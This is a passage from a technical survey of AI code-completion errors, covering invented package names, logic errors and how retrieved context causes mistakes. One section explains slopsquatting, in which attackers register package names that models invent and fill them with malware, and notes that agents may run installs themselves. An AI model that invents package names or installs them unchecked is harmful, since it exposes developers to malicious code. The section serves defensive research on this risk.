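| Python | DeepSeek V3 | 48% |
| Rust | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39% |
| C# | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but the ways the models failed are still informative. Among GPT-4o's failures in Python, 30% came from a package it left off the list, 23% from a listed package the installer couldn't find, and 32% from a wrong version. In one project, the code needed version 4 of a package, but GPT-4o listed version 1. The package installed, but the import failed with `cannot import name 'create_using_usbmux'` because the old version didn't have that function. Giving GPT-4o the correct versions and other settings for the packages it had listed raised its pass rate from 43% to 55% in Python and from 11% to 39% in Rust.

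An import can also work while the matching dependency declaration fails. GPT-4o listed `sqlite3` as a package to install. This module comes with Python, so `import sqlite3` needs no separate package, but the installation failed because the registry had no package matching the declaration.

Four experienced developers did the same task on 40 of the Python projects, and 77.5% of their lists worked, compared with 47.5% of GPT-4o's. The comparison favours the developers, who had 20 minutes per project and could run the code, read the error and correct the list, while the model had one attempt. Current agents can also run the code and correct the list in this way.

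Like GPT-4o, a model completing code at the cursor gets one attempt, but its task is easier because the project already lists its dependencies and the imports at the top of the file show which packages are in use. The model can go wrong when it uses a new package, such as Babel. It can't add the package to a configuration file in another folder, and the developer may not notice the omission until the code runs in another environment.

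### Packages that nobody has published

If the model writes `from invoice_rounding import round_total` and nobody has ever published a package of that name, the error message is the same as for Babel. But `pip install babel` solves the problem, while `pip install invoice_rounding` fails with `No matching distribution found`.

An invented package is therefore a non-existent reference, even though developers tend to classify it as a dependency problem. Checking whether a package exists requires searching the package registry as well as the project and its installed libraries. The shop's server has neither `babel` nor `invoice_rounding`, but the registry lists `babel`, so only `invoice_rounding` is invented.

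A package can have one name for installing and another for importing, so a checker that searches the registry for the import name can wrongly report an error in correct code. For example, `import cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`, and `PIL` comes from `Pillow`. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, corrected this mistake from earlier versions of the paper. The earlier list contained 121 Python package names that five models had all supposedly invented, but 26 of them were correct imports of real packages. Removing such names, together with other corrections, lowered every model's rate of invented package names by about a fifth.

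A missing import is especially hard to tell from an invented package in Rust, where packages are called crates. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave 2,794 coding tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. The resulting code referred to crates 48,494 times, and 22.23% of these references matched nothing on a list of published crates, crates that come with Rust, and known alternative names.

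In 45.47% of the cases without a match, the name belonged to a real module, most often one in Rust's standard library. A typical example is code that refers to `thread` without importing `std::thread`. Adding `use std::thread;` would fix it, so the error is a missing import, not a made-up package. Excluding these cases leaves about 12% of references without a match.

Even that figure is probably too high. Five of the ten most frequent "invented" names, including `tu32`, `thashset` and `ttcplistener`, are real Rust types with a stray `t` in front, apparently because the extraction program misread tab characters in the code. Zheng and colleagues also found that most of the remaining names were within five letters of a real crate's name, and concluded that the models tend to produce plausible names. Some of that similarity may come from the same stray letters.

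Adding the names and descriptions of five relevant crates to the prompt changed the rate by two percentage points at most, and raised it slightly for one model. Asking the model in the prompt to check its own crate names lowered the rate by two to three points. A check outside the model would do more. It would look up whether each name is a crate, a module or neither, and whether the project's `Cargo.toml` declares it.

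These studies all had models write new programs or functions. A model that completes code in an existing file can copy the style of the imports above the cursor, so it should be less likely to invent a package. The risk is highest when the developer is writing the import lines, because the model then has to produce a package name before any code shows what the package is for.

### When someone registers the invented name

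An invented package name usually causes only an error message, unless an attacker has already registered it. Churilov describes this attack, known as slopsquatting. The attacker asks popular models for code, collects the names of packages that don't exist, and uploads a malicious package under one of them. Anyone with an email address can do this, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads. If a developer later asks a model for similar code, gets the same invented name and installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine.

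The most recent measured rates are Churilov's. In April 2026 he asked each of five models roughly 40,000 Python and JavaScript questions, and in November he checked every package name against the live registries.

| Model | Invented names, share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
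| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst in one column and best in the other because it gave no usable code for 32% of the questions. An earlier study of 2023 and 2024 models, using the same questions, found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Open models have since caught up, at least judging by DeepSeek, but the best rate has hardly changed. The table doesn't include the newest and strongest models of late 2026, and the five tested models could not look packages up. An agent that searches the registry before it writes an import should do better.

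All five models invented 104 of the names. An attacker who registers one of those can reach users of several companies' models at once.

So far, few people have registered such names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had become real packages within about six months, and at least one of those carried malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and security researchers also reserve names to protect them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had already hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. Kovacs (2026) reports in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers used this attack against popular AI assistants to run code remotely.

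Accepting a completion only adds an import line to the file and doesn't install anything. The danger comes when the developer runs the code, sees `No module named 'invoice_rounding'`, assumes the package is an undeclared dependency like Babel and runs `pip install invoice_rounding`. That is the right fix for a missing dependency, but if an attacker has registered the invented name, it installs the attacker's package. An agent may run the command by itself. Rust requires an extra step, because its build tool, Cargo, downloads a crate only if `Cargo.toml` declares it. But once someone has added the crate, Cargo can run its code during the build, before the program starts.

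Once an attacker has registered a package name that a model invented, checking that the package exists no longer helps. The installation succeeds, and a filter that allows only published names, like the one in *PackMonitor*, lets the name through. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that this gap is large for small models that developers run locally. Its detector flagged 179 package names in the output of two Llama models, and half were already on PyPI.

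At least 50 of the 90 flags were for `pil`, `faiss` and `tabula`, which are the import names of real packages (`Pillow`, `faiss-cpu` and `tabula-py`), so much of the flagged code may have been correct. Installing a package by its import name would still be risky, because PyPI has a different package called `pil`.

Raj and Sahu trained a classifier to judge packages that do exist, using ten features of the name and its registry entry. Two features, the number of maintainers and whether the entry links to GitHub, accounted for 82% of the weight. A hand-written rule with two features did as well as the classifier. Both features are useful warning signs for a developer about to install an unfamiliar package, but an attacker who knows about them can fake them by adding a link and a few extra accounts.

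## Logic errors

A logic error is code that runs and whose names all resolve, but that does something other than what the developer wanted, such as subtracting the tax instead of adding it. A search of the project can show whether a name exists, but finding a logic error also requires knowing what the code should do. This is often unclear during completion, because the developer has typed only half a function and nobody has written a specification.

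### What the developer wanted

Suppose a customer buys three items at 0.99 euros each, with 20% tax. The code that ended up in the project adds up the lines and rounds once. That gives 2.97 × 1.2 = 3.564, so the bill is 3.56 euros. A completion could round each line instead:

```python
    return sum(round_amount(line.amount * (1 + rate), currency) for line in lines)
```

Each of the three lines now costs 1.188 euros. Rounding each line to 1.19 gives a bill of 3.57 euros, while rounding only the total gives 3.56. Shops use both methods, so whether rounding each line is a logic error depends on the standard the code is meant to follow.

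If the developers rounded once, a completion that rounds a different number of times counts as an error when compared with the reference completion. But the reference records only one acceptable answer. In *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of 200 build failures from four large C and C++ projects, GPT-5 received the failing code and the compiler's message and wrote a repair. Experts judged 82 of the repairs correct, but only 40 matched the developers' own fix. At least 42 correct repairs would therefore count as errors in a comparison with the reference.

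Tests check behaviour, so they can accept any correct implementation. But both ways of rounding pass a test with a single item at 100 euros, and only a test like the one with three items distinguishes them. Tests can also require behaviour that nobody asked for. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of requests in real Python projects and graded their work on each request with hidden tests. The agents failed 4,787 requests. A model that re-ran the doubtful cases traced 795 of these failures (17%) to tests that were stricter than the written request or contradicted it.

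The surrounding code is the only one of these standards that the model can always see. If the shop had a function for refunds that rounded each line, a reviewer would expect `invoice_total` to do the same, since otherwise a full refund could differ from the bill by a cent. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) argues more generally that a model that sees part of a program has to assume something about the rest, and that its answer is right or wrong only relative to that assumed program. With too little context, several assumptions are reasonable, and some of them don't match the real project. On this view, rounding each line is correct for a shop that the model had no reason to rule out.

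A stated intent, such as the comment `# round once, on the total`, makes clear what the code should do. But developers rarely write one before they ask for a completion, and the wording can be ambiguous. *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024) describes a model whose code failed on a task to check whether two words have the "same characters". After the researchers changed the wording to "same set of unique characters", the new code passed every test. They also found that models write wrong code when a function's name suggests a different task from its description.

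An annotator can combine these standards by counting a completion as a logic error if, for some input the function accepts, its result contradicts a comment, a docstring, a valid test or a project convention. If nothing in the project rules the result out, the annotator records only that the completion differs from the reference. Under this rule, rounding each line is a logic error if the project contains the comment or the test with three items.

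### Values, cases, functions and variables

Most logic errors in completions take one of four forms. For the third example, suppose that `money.py` also has a function `truncate_amount`, which cuts off surplus decimals:

```python
# wrong value: the rate is already 0.2, not 20
return round_amount(subtotal * (1 + rate / 100), currency)

# missing case: the Kuwaiti dinar has three decimals
def round_amount(value, currency):
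    """Round to the decimals the currency has. Yen has none."""
    return round(value, 0 if currency == "JPY" else 2)

# wrong function: the bill should be rounded
return truncate_amount(subtotal * (1 + rate), currency)

# wrong variable: subtotal leaves out the tax
total = subtotal * (1 + rate)
return round_amount(subtotal, currency)
```

If code adds the tax rate to the subtotal instead of the tax amount, the bill for a 100-euro subtotal with 20% tax is 100.20 euros instead of 120. Subtracting the tax instead of adding it is the same kind of mistake, but with a wrong operator. In a case from *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024), a model wrote code to find the largest sum but initialized `max_sum` to 0, which gives the wrong answer when every sum is negative.

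In the missing-case error, the docstring states a general rule and gives the yen as an example. The completion handles the yen but treats every other currency as having two decimals. *A Deep Dive* also reports code that works for the examples in the prompt but fails on other inputs. A function that divides by `len(lines)` also has a missing case, because it crashes on an empty invoice but runs correctly on all others.

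Calling the wrong function can turn 23.988 euros into 23.98 instead of 23.99. *ComBench* describes a more serious case in OpenSSL, the encryption library, where the code referred to an undeclared error constant. A comment next to it explained that the other side's public key was probably weak, but the model replaced the constant with `ERR_R_INTERNAL_ERROR`, a general one that it found nearby. The code then compiled but sent a misleading alert to the other computer, so the repair had turned a name error into a logic error. *A Hybrid Approach for EMF Code Generation* (2025), which generates Java code from data models, reports that wrong or wrongly used operations made up 21 of 145 distinct errors.

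With the wrong variable, the shop bills 100 euros, without the tax. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Completion by Comprehension*, explain a common cause of this error. In their example, the model wrote `input_ids`, imitating the similar name `applied_input_ids`. But `input_ids` was an intermediate value that the function had already used, right after defining it. Such a variable is seldom needed again, while one that has been defined but not yet used is probably needed in the next line. In the shop example, the code has already used `subtotal` to compute `total`, but has not yet used `total`.

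Zhao and colleagues' tool, CoCo, therefore gives the model the names that the file defines or imports but has not yet used. This is a rule of thumb, since a later line might need `subtotal` again to print it on the invoice. The rule also helps reviewers, because many editors grey out unused variables.

### One kind of error or a remainder

These four forms have little in common except that none produces an error message. Many studies label a failure a logic error when none of their other labels fits, so the share of logic errors depends on what those other labels are. Cuadron and Gupta attribute 10.6% of failed requests to wrong logic, but they count broken existing behaviour (27.8%), missed requirements (14.1%) and new code that the program never reaches (6.9%) separately. Most of those failures also involve code that runs and does the wrong thing, so a study with a broader label could report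 up to 59% for the same failures.

The boundaries between error types are also hard to apply. When two models labeled an earlier set of 275 failures from the same benchmark, they chose the same one of 17 labels only 55% of the time. When they disagreed, they usually described the same mechanism but labeled it differently.

Three difficult completions show where elimination fails. Suppose `invoice.py` already has a function `quote_total` that mistakenly subtracts the tax, and the project's only test uses an invoice of 100 euros with 20% tax. The developer wants to add the tax and round normally.

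| Returned value | Reference | Test | Nearby code | Developer's intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `round_amount(subtotal + subtotal * rate, currency)` | Differs | Passes | Differs | Right |
| `truncate_amount(subtotal * (1 + rate), currency)` | Differs | Passes | Differs | Wrong |
| `round_amount(subtotal * (1 - rate), currency)` | Differs | Fails | Matches | Wrong |

The first completion is a correct alternative to the reference. It gives the same bills, apart from tiny floating-point differences that the rounding nearly always removes. An annotator who works by elimination would call it a logic error, because its names resolve and its text differs from the reference. But the definition requires an input that produces a wrong result, and there isn't one here.

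The second completion calls a real but unsuitable function. It passes the test because 120 has no decimals to cut off, so the annotator needs an amount such as 23.988 to expose the error. Calling an unsuitable function can also cause a crash. If `RATES.get_regions` returns a list, then `1 + RATES.get_regions(region)` raises a type error on every call. All the names in this completion resolve and no dependency is missing, but it never runs to the end, so it fits none of the three kinds of error. A study that classifies errors by elimination would probably still count it as a logic error.

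The third completion copies a bug that is already in the file. It fits the surrounding code, but it is a logic error because it bills 80 euros. If the developer had copied the same bug, the reference would contain it too, and a benchmark would score the wrong completion as correct.

A logic error is a distinct kind of error only if the annotator can name an input, the wrong result and the standard that makes it wrong. Otherwise, the label only means that the annotator found no other problem.

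### Completing lines that developers once got wrong

Bugs in the code above the cursor can harm a completion even when the model doesn't copy them. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), Dinh, Zhao and colleagues changed operators in unfinished functions. One such change cut the pass rate of CodeGen-2B-mono, a small model of the time, by more than half.

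In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects that has the code before and after each fix. They kept the 546 bugs where the fix changed existing lines, gave each model only the code above the bug, and looked at the first line it wrote. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and four open models with up to 15 billion parameters, and later added DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers.

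A single line can't run by itself, so they measured how similar each completion $s$ was to the buggy line and to the fixed line:

$$\text{score}(s, t) = \frac{LCS(s,t) + LED(s,t)}{2}$$

Here $t$ is one of the two lines. $LCS$ is the length of the longest sequence of characters that both strings contain in the same order, divided by the length of the longer string, and $LED$ is the edit similarity. A score of 1 means that the lines are identical. The other completions count as "close" to whichever line they resemble more, or as neither if both scores are below 0.4. These are the shares of the 546 tasks for five of the models:

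| Model | Fixed line exactly | Buggy line exactly | Closer to fixed | Closer to buggy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 28% | 5% | 6% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 17% | 18% | 16% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 12% | 11% | 20% | 17% | 40% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 10% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14% | 12% | 21% | 21% | 32% |

GPT-4o wrote the known bug, character for character, about as often as it wrote the fix (152 times against 151). On average, the seven original models produced 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones. The models did worse than average on method calls, with about two buggy completions for each correct one.

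Guo and colleagues state that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but the share calculated from the counts in their results is 39.8% (415 of 1,043 buggy completions). For GPT-4o, 83% of buggy completions had bugs identical to the historical ones, which is 28% of all its tasks.

They attribute the copied bugs to memorization, since the buggy versions were probably in the training data. A second test gives this some support. On newer bugs, from 2021 to 2023, GPT-4o wrote the exact buggy line in only 6% of cases and the exact fixed line in 11%. However, the two collections may differ in other ways, and a model can also repeat a bug it hasn't seen before. In one case, a Java method needed an iterator for each of two paths, `p1` and `p2`. For the second path, both the original developer and GPT-3.5 wrote `p1.getPathIterator(null)`, a mistake anyone can make by copying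 a line and forgetting to change the variable.

The even split between correct and buggy completions applies only to lines that developers had got wrong before. On ordinary lines from the same projects, GPT-4 reproduced the developers' code exactly 30% of the time, compared with 12% on the previously buggy lines. The similarity score is a rough measure, because a line can resemble the buggy version without containing the bug. Ten volunteers sorted 300 completions by hand and agreed with the score on 84% of them, but on only 74% of those scored as close to the fix.

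The models also had less context than a real completion tool, because their input left out the code below the line and the project's other files. The study doesn't cover current models, so the rates may have changed.

Having a model answer several times and choosing the most typical answer did not help. Of the chosen completions that resembled either the buggy or the fixed version, about half still resembled the buggy one. Voting can only remove unusual mistakes, and here the model's usual answer often contained the bug.

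### What remains after other errors are repaired

*Toward Executable Repository-Level Code Generation via Environment Alignment* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures by elimination. In its system, EnvGraph, a model writes a whole project from a description, and the system then runs it. If a package is missing or has the wrong version, EnvGraph attributes the failure to that. Otherwise it checks for broken references between the project's own files, and it classifies the failure as a logic error only if it finds neither problem. This order makes sense because a missing package stops the program before any later mistake can show. The model then uses the diagnosis to revise the project, for up to four rounds.

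The researchers inspected the projects that still failed on a benchmark of 38 tasks and gave each one a main cause. Logic faults, meaning projects that ran without doing what the description required, were the largest group for all three models. The percentages match the counts in the third column, which the paper doesn't state:

| Model | Logic faults, share of failures | Matching count | Share of all 38 projects |
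|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.62% | 13 of 32 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.71% | 16 of 35 | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 39.39% | 13 of 33 | 34% |

With so few projects, changing one label shifts a share by about three percentage points. The other failures came from badly structured packages, mismatched calls between files and unfinished code. Pan and colleagues also found environment problems in 31% to 69% of failures in projects that the models wrote without EnvGraph. Those projects came from a different benchmark, so the difference between the two sets of figures doesn't measure EnvGraph's effect.

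Even a proper before-and-after comparison would be easy to misread, because a share depends on the other errors as well. If $L$ is the number of logic errors and $N$ the number of all other errors, the share of logic errors is

$$\frac{L}{L + N}$$

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 completions in the shop and 200 are wrong: 80 have non-existent references, 40 have missing dependencies and 80 have logic errors. The share of logic errors is 80/200, or 40%. A better search then fixes 60 of the non-existent references and changes nothing else. Now 140 completions are wrong, and the share of logic errors has risen to 80/140, or 57%, although the tool has improved and still makes 80 logic errors.

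The number of logic errors can also rise, because a name error can hide a logic error in the same completion. If 15 of the 60 repaired completions also subtract the tax, the count goes from 80 to 95, although the model reasons no worse than before. *ClassEval-Pro* (2026), a benchmark in which models write whole Python classes, has results that fit this explanation. When models wrote the class all at once, 50% of the sampled failures were logic errors and 44% were dependency errors, such as missing fields or methods. When they wrote the simplest methods first and built on those, 67% were logic errors. The best model's pass rate was almost the same either way, at 45.6% and 46.3%, so the number of logic errors probably rose along with their share. Each sample had only 100 failures, all from classes in which at least one method worked.

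A repair can also create a logic error, as in the OpenSSL case. All 200 failures in *ComBench* began as compiler errors. After GPT-5's repairs, 54 still didn't compile, and 64 compiled but no longer did what the developers intended. Logic errors made up 54% of the 118 remaining failures, although *ComBench* also counts some violations of a project's conventions as wrong behaviour.

For the same reason, the 52% share of logic errors among poor completions at WeChat isn't enough to conclude that models reason badly. The number of logic errors per 1,000 completions is easier to interpret. In the shop, that number stays at 80 when the search improves, unless the wrong names were hiding other mistakes, in which case it rises to 95.

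## How absent, misleading, outdated and unused context leads to errors

To complete `rate = RATES.lookup(region, on_date)`, a model needs the prompt to supply the method's name and arguments. This can go wrong in four ways:

| Context condition | Text from other files in the prompt | A likely completion |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing about `RateTable` | `RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)` |
| Misleading | `SHIPPING.get_rate(region, weight)` | `RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)` |
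| Outdated | `def lookup(self, region):` | `RATES.lookup(region)` |
| Unused | `def lookup(self, region, on_date):` | `RATES.get_rate(region, on_date)` |

Context is absent when the prompt doesn't show the needed definition. It is misleading when a snippet is correct and current but describes something else that looks similar. It is outdated when it describes an earlier version of the code, and unused when the prompt contains the current definition but the completion contradicts it.

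Each condition applies to one piece of information, so a single prompt can have several. For example, it might contain an old copy of `rates.py` and nothing from `money.py`. A reviewer can't infer the condition from the completion alone, because three of the four rows end in the same call.

### When the definition is absent

Without the definition, the model guesses a common name such as `get_rate`. It can also fail when the search finds only part of what it needs. *SpecAgent* describes a case from Flask, a Python web framework, in which the model had to write the function `abort`. The correct code uses `aborter`, a member of the `current_app` object.

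The search tool in this test, RepoMap, lists the names and function signatures in the files that the current file imports. For `globals.py`, it listed ten names, including `current_app`, without their types or members. Finding `aborter` requires following the import to `current_app` and then going to its class, `Flask`. RepoMap took only the first step, and the completion failed its tests. In the shop, a tool with this limit would show the model `RATES` but not its method `lookup`.

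Absent context can also cause errors that leave every name intact. Three more cases from the same study show this:

- In the plotting library seaborn, the function `tick` should call a helper, `_parse_for_log_params`. A word search missed the helper because its name and description share nothing with `tick`, and the model did without it.
- In more-itertools, a library of tools for looping over data, the function `divide` should return iterators. The word search missed the type declaration that says so, and the completion used the wrong type.
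- In the same library, `make_decorator` has a parameter `result_index` that gives the position at which to insert a value. RepoMap showed signatures but no examples of use, and the completion ignored the parameter.

The SpecAgent paper estimated the effect of absent context by building an agent that could see the finished function. The agent collected up to twelve helpful snippets from the project, and a filter removed any that gave the answer away. The small model Qwen3-8B passed the tests for 394 of 980 functions with these snippets, 172 with ordinary word search (BM25), and 159 with only the current file.

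The remaining 586 functions failed even with snippets chosen by an agent that knew the answer. Some of those snippets may still have been poor. Only 265 functions succeeded when a different model, Qwen3-Coder, ran the agent, so the result depends on the agent's model and 394 isn't necessarily the maximum. But a model of this size would probably still make many errors with a better search.

### When a similar snippet misleads the model

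A snippet can closely resemble the text before the cursor and still concern a different object. Suppose the search finds these lines in the shop's sales report:

```python
    total = sum(line.amount for line in lines)
    label = f"Sales: {round(total, 2)}"
```

The first line looks like the start of `invoice_total`, so the model may also copy the rounding to two decimals, which is fine for a chart label but a logic error on a bill in yen. If the model copies a name instead, it can produce a non-existent reference. In the Neo4j case, a snippet with a `values` method led the model to invent the attribute `__values`.

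Early evidence comes from the 2023 *RepoCoder* experiments, in which Zhang and colleagues searched up to four times, each time adding the model's last draft to the query. They compared the results on 1,600 calls to project functions, using GPT-3.5-Turbo:

| Searches | Newly correct | Newly wrong | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 545 |
| 1 | 258 | 40 | 763 |
| 2 | 70 | 46 | 787 |
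| 3 | 90 | 83 | 794 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | 790 |

The first search fixed far more completions than it broke, but the third fixed 90 and broke 83. Zhang and colleagues inspected failures by hand and attributed most to misleading snippets. In their example, functions with the same name take different parameters in different files, and the search returns a call to the wrong function.

They don't say how many failures they inspected or how many had this cause. They also found that many completions counted as wrong were correct but written differently from the reference, so some of the "newly wrong" cases are not errors.

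Newer models still lose correct answers in this way. Dai and colleagues tested completion on 3,000 lines per language, first with only the current file as context and then with code from other files added. With the current file alone, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B got 771 Python lines exactly right. Adding the other code fixed 237 lines and broke 126, about one in six of the lines it had gotten right. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost 138 of 489, more than one in four. A third of the test lines needed nothing from other files, so the extra code could only distract the models on those lines.

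### When the snippet comes from an old version

Old code can reach the prompt when a tool searches an index built before the latest commit, reuses context it prepared earlier, or reads an outside copy of the project. This old code looks convincing because it comes from the right project and has the right function name.

Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, tested what models do with such snippets. They went through the recent history of five Python libraries (click, flask, httpx, requests and rich) and collected 17 commits that changed a function's parameters. In 13 of them the number of parameters changed by one. This is an example from click, a library for command-line programs, without its type annotations:

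```python
# before the commit
def _nullpager(stream, generator, color): ...

# after the commit
def _nullpager(stream, color): ...
```

The model had to complete a short function that calls the changed one. The prompt asked it to call the helper "shown in the retrieved context" and gave no hint of which version was current. A program then checked by pattern matching whether the call fitted the old parameters or the new ones. The researchers ran each of the 17 cases under five conditions, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-4.1 mini:

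| Snippets in the prompt | Outdated calls by Qwen | Outdated calls by GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Old version only | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| None | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Current version, then old | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Old version, then current | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |

With the current version, Qwen made 17 correct calls and GPT-4.1 mini made 15. With no snippet, each model made only one correct call, to `Session.get` from the popular library `requests`, which both models probably knew from training. Each model's other 16 calls fitted neither version.

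Absent and outdated context therefore both lead to failure, but a model with no snippet writes something that matches no version of the function, while a model with an old snippet writes a call that would have been correct before the commit. Of the 28 outdated calls, 22 left out a new argument and five kept one that the commit had removed. In the remaining case, Qwen wrote its own copy of the helper with the old parameters and called that copy.

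A missing argument usually causes an error as soon as the line runs. In the shop, `RATES.lookup(region)` stops with a message that `on_date` is missing. But if the developers had given the new parameter a default, such as today's date, the outdated call would run and cause a logic error, because the shop would tax an invoice for last December at today's rate.

Adding the current version to a prompt that contained the old one cut outdated calls from 88.2% to 23.5% for Qwen and from 76.5% to 29.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. The order of the old and current snippets did not change the totals. So a search that returns old code leads to far fewer outdated calls if it also returns the current code.

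The models may just have copied whatever they saw. A model that always copied the parameters in front of it would make correct calls from the current version and outdated calls from the old one, which is nearly what happened. The instruction to call the function in the snippet also encourages copying. Weng and colleagues argue against this explanation because the models made no outdated calls when they saw only the current version, but a model that always copied would make none either.

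The conditions with both versions are more informative because the model has to choose, but the parameters of the function to complete may hint at which version to call. In the one prompt the researchers print, those parameters are `stream`, `color` and `generator`. The old `_nullpager` takes all three, and the current one takes only two. A model that tries to use every parameter would pick the old version here, and Qwen did so in both orders. If the other prompts follow the same pattern, this habit would favour the current version whenever the commit added an argument, which may explain some of the improvement.

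The study has several other limits:

- With 17 cases, the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for Qwen's rate with only the old version runs from 66% to 97%, and for GPT-4.1 mini from 53% to 90%.
- The pattern matching can miss a valid call that is written in an unusual way. The researchers suspect this in one case from httpx.
- Both models are small by current standards.
- All the changes concern parameters and lie one commit apart. The test has no renamed or deleted functions, and none that kept their parameters but changed their behaviour.
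- The researchers kept only cases that Qwen solved with the current version. Before this filter there were 19 cases, and Qwen made outdated calls in 15 of them (79%).

The rates also don't show how often a real tool retrieves old code. Weng and colleagues describe them as an upper bound on the harm when a tool does retrieve it. In their earlier trials, strong models ignored misleading snippets if the task named the version the developer wanted. Developers rarely name the version when they request a completion at the cursor, though a comment or a recent call in the same file could indicate it.

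They suggest labelling each snippet with its commit, rebuilding the index when the project changes, and checking that the results include the current definition, but they have not tested these remedies. Another option is to search the files directly at the time of the request, so no index can become outdated. This search can still return old code if the project keeps it in its documentation or in a copied folder.

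### When the right snippet is there and the model ignores it

In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, the model called the local `processData` instead of the imported `processPurchase`. Both calls take the same arguments, `(product, quantity)`, so the mistake can't be detected from the arguments. In their other example, the model created a new user and then called `dbConnection.connect()` instead of `newUser.save()`, which handles the database itself.

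Both mistakes are logic errors if the wrong method exists and runs. A model can also invent a name when it doesn't use the definition in its prompt. In the 2023 *RepoCoder* experiments, Zhang and colleagues put real examples of the required call into the prompt for 1,046 test cases. GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced the developers' call exactly in 56% of cases, up from 34% with the current file alone. Some of the other 44% were correct calls written differently, and some needed arguments that the examples didn't show, but in others the model probably failed to use the examples.

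A better search can't fix this problem, so Dai and colleagues changed the model. Their method, IntentCoder, uses reinforcement learning, which means that the model writes several completions for each task and training favours the ones with the highest reward. The main part of the reward multiplies two scores:

$$R = (1 + F_1) \times ES$$

Here $ES$ is the edit similarity between the completion and the reference. $F_1$ measures how well the names in the two agree, from 0 for no shared names to 1 for identical sets. The call `processData(product, quantity)` shares two of its three names with the reference, so $F_1$ is 0.67. Its edit similarity is 0.79, because most of the characters match. The reward is 1.67 × 0.79 = 1.32, or 66% of the maximum of 2. Edit similarity alone would give it 79% of the maximum, so the combined reward penalises a wrong name more heavily.

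The trained model also writes a short note about the developer's intent before it completes the line. The note averages 20 tokens and adds less than 25 milliseconds on average. These are the shares of lines that each model completed exactly:

| Model | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| The same model after ordinary fine-tuning | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| The same model after IntentCoder training | 35.9% | 42.5% |
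| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, without extra training | 29.4% | 35.1% |

The trained 7B model beat a model more than four times its size, although both had the same code in their prompts. Better use of that code can explain only part of the gain. Ordinary fine-tuning on reference completions achieved most of the gain. The 7B model's training also improved its completion of lines that need nothing from other files, and rewarded it for stopping after one line, which the test requires.

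### Choosing and ordering the context

Adding more code to the prompt makes it less likely that a definition is absent, but it also brings in more code that can mislead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Context Pruning*, measured the balance with six open models of the time, on 2,655 Python lines that need information from other files. The table shows how often each model reproduced the developers' code exactly:

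| Model | Current file only | Five retrieved snippets | All files | All files, signatures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 16.72% | 17.28% | 6.18% | 9.83% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 28.14% | 32.65% | 33.94% | 34.73% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 21.92% | 24.45% | 28.32% | 30.02% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 22.98% | 26.26% | 31.45% | 31.26% |
| CodeGemma-2B | 20.64% | 22.89% | 26.93% | 27.34% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 30.58% | 32.89% | 36.69% | 38.31% |

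Five of the six models did best with the project's files in the prompt. The smallest, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, lost almost two thirds of its correct answers with those files included. Its score also fell when the researchers added only the files that the current file imports, and fell further as they added more distant ones.

In a large project, "all files" meant a random selection of files, because the models could read only about 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. The researchers joined the files in random order and cut off the beginning of any longer prompt. When they put the imported files closest to the cursor, the five larger models gained another one to three percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the cut, since the order determined which files stayed in the prompt.

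The last column shows the results after the researchers removed the bodies of all functions, along with any code outside functions and classes. This had little effect, and most models did slightly better. To write a call to `RATES.lookup`, a model needs only the function's name and parameters. Signatures are also shorter than full functions, so more files fit into the prompt.

In the more-itertools case the signature wasn't enough, because the name `result_index` didn't indicate what to do with the parameter. The pruning results also fit this. When the context held signatures plus the complete imported files, restoring the full text of ten selected functions raised CodeGemma-7B's score from 39.17% to 42.63%. A few relevant function bodies therefore helped more than including every body.

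More recent work finds that how a tool ranks and joins its snippets also matters. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GrepRAG*, had a model write about ten text-search commands for each completion, usually for the names of classes, methods and variables. The tool ranked the results by word overlap and put the top ten into the prompt, up to 4,096 tokens. With DeepSeek-V3.2-EXP, it reproduced 38.6% of the Python lines exactly, compared with 25.0% for BM25 search and 15.6% with no snippets.

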